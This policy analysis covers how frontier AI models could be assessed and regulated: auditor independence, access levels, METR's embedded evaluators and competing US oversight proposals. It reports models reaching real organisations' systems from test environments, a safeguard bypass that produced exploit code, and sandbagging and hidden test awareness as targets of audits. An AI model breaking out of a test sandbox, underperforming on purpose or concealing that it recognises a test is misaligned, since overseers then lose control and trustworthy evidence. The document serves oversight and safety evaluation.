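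Some critics think no schedule of checks would be enough. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Common Dreams reports would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waiting periods too short and argues that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one by one, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

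Their objection is serious because current tests can miss dangerous abilities. A regulator could respond by treating an unclear result as a reason to wait, which would bring Amodei's plan closer to a pause. But enforcing the ban in the Casar and Sanders bill would also require a capability threshold, since officials would have to decide when a model surpasses human abilities. The temporary pause needs a less exact threshold because it could stop all training above a certain amount of compute, including much that is harmless.

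Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first argument applies mainly to a pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against an agreement that included China, if each side could verify the other's compliance.

### Updates to released models

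A developer can change a model many times after release, and repeating the full assessment each time would be wasteful. Anthropic's framework would require a new system card when a new model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any covered model the company has deployed, or when it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second condition is useful because loosening a filter can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

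However, the developer decides what counts as "material". If each of ten updates improves a model by 5%, none of them may seem important, but together they improve it by 63%. A regulator could catch this combined improvement by requiring the developer to compare each update with the last fully assessed version. New tools should count as updates too, since they can add abilities without changing the weights.

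Most updates would need only a short set of repeat tests, with a full assessment if the results change noticeably. Updates that only tighten safeguards should go out immediately, since a delay would leave users with the less safe version.

### Models that anyone can download

In June the US government forced Anthropic to take its hosted models offline, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. An open-weight release therefore needs a stricter check than a hosted one. The assessor should test the model without safeguards, because users can remove them, and should try to make it more dangerous by fine-tuning it with a budget that an attacker could realistically have. The same model could then pass the check for a hosted release but fail the one for an open-weight release. A developer could also offer the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights,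 so that some problems appear while it can still withdraw the model.

The developer obligations in Anthropic's framework contain no separate rule for open-weight models. In extreme cases, an agency could restrict access to models already in use, but this does little about copies on other people's computers. The revenue threshold also suits open-weight developers poorly, since a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Such a company would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

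Stricter rules have drawbacks, because open models are cheap to use and outside researchers can study them freely. The rules would also miss many of the most capable open models. Hot Air reports that Chinese laboratories have published new flagship weights nearly every month this year, and a US law for domestic developers wouldn't stop them. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, blocking an American one adds little protection. But if regulators accepted that argument every time, the least careful developer in the world would set the standard.

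Some of the protection therefore has to come from outside the rules for developers. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic proposes ways to make attacks harder "wherever the capability originates". One is checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from a downloaded model still has trouble obtaining the materials. Anthropic also recommends this on its policy page.

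## Who should assess the models, and what access do they need?

Outside assessors should check the most capable models before release, because the developer profits from a favourable result. To check the most important safety claims, they need not only the model's answers but also a version with the safeguards removed, some access to the model's internals, and access to the company's records and staff. No single group has the skill, independence, capacity and security clearance to do all of this, so a standard has to divide the work.

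### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Weak, since its employer wants to release | Largest | Some staff may lack it |
| Private audit firm | Good at procedure and confidentiality, but may have to hire AI experts | Depends on who pays and who chooses it | Can grow if clients pay | Varies |
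| Nonprofit evaluator | Experienced in testing frontier models | Better, but it needs the developer's permission | Small | Varies |
| Government testers | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Hiring is difficult | Yes |

The developer's own team will always run most of the tests, since it gets the model first and knows how the company trained it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* says safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Outsiders also notice things that insiders miss. Testers at UK AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

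Private firms such as accountants and security testers are used to handling confidential material. They can hire more people if clients pay them, but that income gives them a reason to please the client. Nonprofits sometimes work for free, as METR did when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. They still depend on developers for access, which a company can refuse to a group whose last report it disliked.

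Government testers have the same problem when access is voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Only a legal right of access would stop a developer from withholding its most worrying model from testers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favours mostly private auditing under public oversight. It argues that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that one institution shouldn't hold all the power over AI oversight. In its June framework, Anthropic says it would like a government agency to be able to do the whole assessment itself, perhaps eventually replacing outside evaluators. The argument for government testers is strongest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the best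 information is often classified. Government testers have less of an advantage in judging whether a company follows its own rules, which is ordinary work for auditors.

### What each kind of access lets an assessor check

| Access | Claims the assessor can check | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the product behaves, and whether its safeguards resist attack | Little, though details of an unreleased model could leak |
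| A model with safeguards removed | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | Someone could steal or misuse a version that answers dangerous requests |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model cheated, recognised the test or held back, if it wrote this down | Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning |
| Internal activity or weights | Whether the model recognised the test without saying so, or has hidden abilities | Theft of the weights, or of trade secrets about the model's design |
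| Company documents and staff | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | Trade secrets, security plans and private data |

An assessor that sees only a model's outputs can find problems but can conclude little if it finds none. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5's abilities on five tasks, with API access for 10 business days. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

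Removing the safeguards is the most useful next step for an assessor concerned about misuse. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps an assessor explain a result. If a model fails a hacking task, for example, its reasoning may show that it misread the instructions, which would make the failure poor evidence of safety. The written reasoning can be incomplete, however, because a model can also reason without writing its thoughts down.

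With access to a model's internals, an assessor can look for reasoning that the model doesn't write out. If the assessor can also train a copy of the model, the assessor can check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on evaluations.

Documents and interviews can reveal problems that studying a model's weights may not, such as a test the company skipped or a bad result it left out of its system card. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This allowed METR to examine Anthropic's reasoning closely, but not to repeat its experiments.

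### Why interpretability requirements need deep access

A requirement to check a model's internals does little if outsiders can't verify the results. Suppose a developer reports that its probe found signs in 5% of safety tests that the model knew it was being tested. An assessor who can see only the model's outputs can't measure the probe's errors, train a better probe, or suppress the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes, so the regulator would have to trust the developer's figure.

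The assessor also needs some of the developer's records, including those that could show whether the developer trained the model against the probe. The assessor must confirm that the model it examined is the one customers will get. Access to training data helps, since Anthropic's AI auditors rarely found a planted objective without it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* found that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that access to models' internals remained very limited. If a law required checks of a model's internals but gave assessors only API access, nobody outside the company could confirm most of the resulting reports.

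### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Some work for groups that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such groups could gain from a rule requiring audits. But the paper is unusually frank about how little an inexpensive audit can establish.

It proposes that auditors examine the company as a whole: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. A favourable finding about one model can be correct but misleading. For example, a company's public chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a version with far more permissions. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the audit, or guard its public service well and its model weights badly.

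Assessors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. In each area, they would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are terrible.

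| Level | What the auditor sees | Time and rough cost | What could still go unnoticed | When it might be possible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, the option to switch filters off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need better elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
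| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models' internals, training data, relevant internal communications, and anything else the auditor asks for | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
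| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor would take much of the company's account on trust. It might report that in three weeks it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would also use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, so AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an interpretability requirement makes much sense. AAL-3 adds thorough interpretability research on the company's models.

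AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying to cheat, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. It would probably need government involvement and auditors with security clearances.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates were guesses that depended on investment, so a legislator shouldn't treat them as a timetable. The costs are also very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is minor for a company with billions in revenue, so money is a weak reason for the largest developers to refuse.

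A more serious objection is that auditors don't yet have good methods. In September, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science did not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider can easily prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company ran its alignment tests honestly, but the tests might still measure the wrong thing.

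Cotra's objection applies mainly to audits that certify a model as safe. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its weights and reported bad results. When evaluating the risk of loss of control, an assessor should publish as much of its evidence as possible so that other researchers can challenge its method.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, the White House Accord called for outside auditors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

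Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify doing so. Employee-like access is therefore not the same as white-box access. An assessor could measure activations without knowing the full design, but would find them harder to interpret.

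Anthropic plans three levels of access for its evaluators:

1. **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
2. **Broader information.** The evaluator can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute.
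3. **Employee-like access.** The publication rights are similar to those at the second level. Only METR has this access so far.

At the third level, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's conduct. This is an improvement on the Opus 5.5 evaluation a month earlier, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Companies didn't offer such terms readily. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

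A separate METR project shows what assessors can learn with deep access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used interviews and data on unreleased models to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, higher than the 1.7-fold figure in a recent Anthropic system card because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An assessor limited to released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

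METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. It reviewed the company's August risk report and accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The public can't fully check METR's work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster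 and increase the risk.

This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone. A government agency or a second assessor could read the unredacted report under a duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A standard should require this review whenever a finding depends on redacted evidence.

Deep access also depends on staff feeling free to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A standard could prevent such disputes by protecting employees who answer an approved assessor's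 questions and by specifying what they may share.

### Keeping developers from choosing lenient assessors

A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor will prefer one that asks for little and reaches favorable conclusions. The assessor knows this, and may soften a report to get the next contract even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent.

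Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, has the same weakness. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and the two companies run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Accenture may still do honest work, but if it upsets Anthropic, it could lose much more than an evaluation contract.

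In its June framework, Anthropic suggests several remedies, including having government agencies rate assessors on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. This would make leniency visible, but an assessor whose client demanded heavy redactions might look less rigorous than it was, so the agency would need to see the full reports.

**Random assignment** deals with the problem more directly. If one of five qualified assessors is lenient, a developer with a free choice can pick that one every time. Under random assignment, the developer would have a 20% chance of getting the lenient assessor, and if the agency assigned two different assessors, at least one would be strict. The framework suggests drawing from highly rated assessors, particularly in high-stakes cases.

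With **pooled funding**, developers pay into a common fund, and someone else decides which assessors to pay. An assessor could then criticise one company without losing its income. It would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding, so developers shouldn't control the fund.

**Cooling-off periods** would make people wait before moving between a developer and an assessor, because an evaluator might be lenient with a company they hoped to join. But many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked at a frontier company. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that if a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without such ties.

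In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Those thresholds are hard to apply to AI assessors because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get almost 17% from each.

Random assignment and pooled funding are the most important of these remedies because the developer no longer controls who assesses its models or how the assessor is paid. Disclosure rules are easier to introduce, but learning that an assessor has a conflict of interest doesn't give readers a better assessment to rely on.

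### Keeping the tests secure

An outside assessment can cause harm. In 2026, several models got into real organisations' systems from test environments. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July and blamed them on mistakes in outside partners' test set-ups. The three cases involved only six runs, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026).

Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached other organisations' systems in January, but nobody noticed until August. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Spot checks can easily miss failures this rare, so assessors need to monitor a test environment throughout the test.

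Anthropic has resumed outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after a temporary pause, with new requirements for the organisations that run high-risk tests (Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*). Broadly, assessors have to keep the test environment off the internet, check its settings before every run, and first let the model try to escape under close supervision, according to Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell. They also have to confirm that each task is solvable, which is sensible because a model that can't finish a task by legitimate means may try illegitimate ones.

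People may attack assessors too. In March, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic's framework would require any outside party with access to risky versions of a model to protect those versions in proportion to the harm a leak could cause.

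A small nonprofit would struggle to guard a model as well as its developer does. It could instead test the model on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch the tests and learn the questions. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hide data from the computer's owner, could solve both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

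Developers also shouldn't have the last word on security requirements, because a company could set them so high that its critics can't qualify. A government agency or a common industry standard could set the same requirements for everyone.

### Are there enough qualified assessors?

There are enough independent evaluators to examine a few leading companies, but too few to assess the whole industry regularly and in depth. Most are small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

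Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six-person team is too small to audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His criticism is fair if people treat the team's work as a full audit. Six people can still investigate a few important questions well, provided they say what they had no time to examine.

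Placing a team of six at each of six developers would require 36 people. If Krell is right and each team had to be five times as large, the total would be 180, with expertise in fields as different as biology, computer security and interpretability. Companies are also discussing a ban on evaluators working at two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to find enough experts and harder for evaluators to compare companies.

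*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests accrediting auditors and training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. It also recommends legal protection for assessors who act in good faith. Without it, a small group might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue over a critical report. The FRONTIER Act's plan to license private assessors could encourage people to enter the field, but requiring a licence with high standards would at first reduce the number who qualify.

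Until the field grows, a regulator could require an AAL-1 assessment of every frontier developer and reserve scarce experts for AAL-2 work on the few developers whose models pose the greatest risk. Random assignment of assessors would also have to begin with those few developers, because it works only if several qualified assessors are available.

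## Who could set and enforce the standards within a country?

An assessor can report that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to decide whether the developer may release it. In the EU, the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market. The United States has no body with a legal duty to make that decision. Companies and members of Congress disagree about whether a government agency, an industry-funded organisation or the developer should make it. A disputed release needs a review that finishes before launch, a power to stop the launch, and quick access to a court. No current proposal clearly provides all three.

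### The June 2026 restriction

The US government has already taken frontier models offline without any such system. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

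The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

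Officials may have had good reason to worry about a model that writes working attacks when asked to repair code. But they had published no rule on how serious a safeguard failure had to be before they would act. Anthropic therefore couldn't know in advance what it had to fix, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the department would have treated a rival the same way. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient. The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August did little to resolve these problems, because it is also unpublished.

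### Five designs

OpenAI and Anthropic published two of the main proposals within eight days of each other in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models. Anthropic proposed an agency that could act against unsafe models, which Anthropic's chief executive compares to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

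In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that would license private verifiers. The remaining option is for the industry to regulate itself.

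| Design | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Who decides on release | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agency | Developers and evaluators, perhaps under government standards | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later the government | The developer, a common fund or the government | The developer, unless the agency or a court intervenes | The developer, in court |
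| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the industry | The developer at first, later the body | Not specified |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | CAISI, working with developers | CAISI | The government | The developer | Not specified, but CAISI couldn't block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, subject to government approval | The verifiers | The developer, which hires the verifier | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | The developer, first to the department and later in court |
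| Self-regulation | Industry groups and developers | Developers or firms they hire | Developers | The developer | Nobody outside the company |

### Anthropic's agency

The FAA has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground a fleet afterwards. Amodei argues in his essay accompanying the framework that frontier models are now like aircraft, because they are essential to the economy but could kill many people if developers build or run them badly.

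Anthropic's framework is less strict than that comparison suggests. A developer would have to engage an independent evaluator "regularly", and the evaluator would review the company's latest risk report. The framework doesn't require the developer to wait for this review before each release. The agency would check for four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
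2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards active.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model that customers were already using.

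Anthropic suggests several limits on these powers, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy and hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. Developers could challenge its decisions through a fast-track court review. Another limit would allow the agency to act only on one of the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. This limit would make it hard to repeat the June restriction under the new law, but it could leave the agency unable to act if secret intelligence pointed to a danger that both the developer and a competent evaluator had missed.

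### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme in which developers give the body access to a model up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones without developers' help. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the risks became serious enough.

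The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal, according to TechCentral. Their support is useful because the scheme depends on cooperation, but they would also be expected to welcome a scheme that required little of them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA is stricter than the first stage of Hassabis's plan, because firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join and FINRA can expel them.

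The proposal says little about who would supervise the body. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would do it. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. But it specialises in financial markets, so it would have little basis of its own for overruling the body on a question about viruses.

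### OpenAI's stronger CAISI

OpenAI wants Congress to start by making CAISI permanent and giving it more money, staff and access to classified computers. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and had lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job.

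Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This is a good solution because it protects the developer from an endless wait without rewarding it for submitting a model when the testers are overloaded.

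OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers who want government contracts a reason to cooperate. But the ban doesn't clearly extend to models that were evaluated and did badly.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license "independent verification organizations". To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

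Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is flexible, but it requires verifiers to compare quantities that nobody can measure well. Two honest verifiers could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies that risk.

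The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it draws on the expertise of private specialists and avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an advocacy group, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill provides some of that accountability. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. The main threat to a verifier would therefore be losing its licence, so accountability would depend heavily on how closely the under secretary monitors verifiers.

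The bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not a verifier had warned of the risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Senate was also working on a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Its negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker cites.

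### Self-regulation

AI companies already write some standards together through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside firms can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

Companies can update such criteria quickly, and a government could later adopt the ones that work. But a developer can stay out of the group, as xAI does with the Frontier Model Forum, and a member that dislikes a result can usually leave the group or ignore the result. Self-regulation is therefore more useful for developing test methods than for settling disputes.

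### A disputed biology test

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model at the end of a 30-day review. On day 25, the assessor reports that the model could give a small group serious help with a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and still wants to launch on day 30.

The agency Anthropic proposes could act on the assessor's finding even if the developer's own assessment found no serious risk, because either document can establish the fourth violation. If the law required the agency to go to court first, the agency would have only five days to get an order. Anthropic suggests allowing a provisional remedy when a catastrophe is imminent, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. However, the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so the developer could argue that the agency must wait until launch. A bill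 would have to say explicitly that the rule also covers planned releases.

In the voluntary phase of **Hassabis's standards body**, the developer could launch the model on day 30. In the mandatory phase, the model wouldn't have passed, so the developer couldn't offer it in the United States but might still launch it elsewhere. Hassabis doesn't describe an appeal, but if the body followed FINRA's example, the developer could appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

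Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend stronger safeguards, but the developer could still launch on day 30 if it published the finding and its response. If CAISI wanted two more weeks to repeat the test, the developer could launch at the deadline without a final result. The developer might still have to pay damages if the model caused severe harm.

The **FRONTIER Act** has no 30-day review, so the outcome would depend on how the verifier described the risk. If the verifier called it serious but not imminent, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and could launch in the meantime. The under secretary could order a second assessment to check the finding, but couldn't hold the release while waiting for it. If the verifier considered the risk imminent, the dispute could run as follows:

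- **Day 28.** The verifier has to refer the case to the commerce secretary by now. Suppose the secretary immediately issues a provisional order that stops the launch.
- **Day 38.** This is the developer's last chance to request a hearing.
- **Day 68.** The department has to decide the case by now if the developer applied on the last day. The department has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
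- **Day 73.** The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one.

A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but before the order became final, a court could hear only constitutional claims.

Under **self-regulation**, the developer would decide. If it broke a promise in its safety framework not to release a model that an assessor considered too dangerous, state officials might be able to penalise it.

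Legislators could make an assessor's adverse finding trigger an automatic hold of, say, 14 days while a second assessor repeats the disputed test. After that, the agency would have to let the developer launch unless it persuaded a court to extend the hold. If the finding is wrong, the developer would lose some revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival during the short delay, but releasing the model despite a correct finding could contribute to an epidemic that nobody can reverse.

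### Would leading companies control the regulator?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, considers the proposals an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their regulators. In a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their models worried them. He accused them of wanting evaluators who would police their competitors and an approval process that would replace product liability.

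*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in the same conservative outlet, Townhall, compares the proposals with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to the column, didn't approve a single new major airline in 40 years. The comparison is a useful warning, but it is imperfect because the board could reject an airline on the ground that the market didn't need another. An AI regulator that could consider only safety would have less room to protect established companies.

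Safety regulators can still become too close to an industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate work to developers, because so much of the expertise is inside a few companies. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for dangerous progress also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that developers have to contribute, but wants the public body to publish the methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them.

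This concern applies most to OpenAI's and Hassabis's designs, since developers would help write the tests in both. In Hassabis's, they would also provide most of the money. His plan to write secret tests later would help, as would a compulsory fee, which companies couldn't withhold after an unwelcome result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the danger is that a verifier would want to keep its client.

Sacks is right that developers don't need permission to slow down, and that liability gives them a reason to be careful. Strict product-liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability works best when victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and after an engineered epidemic neither may be possible. Approval can also coexist with liability. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with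 federal rules would not give a company immunity under state law, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits.

### Political misuse and arbitrary decisions

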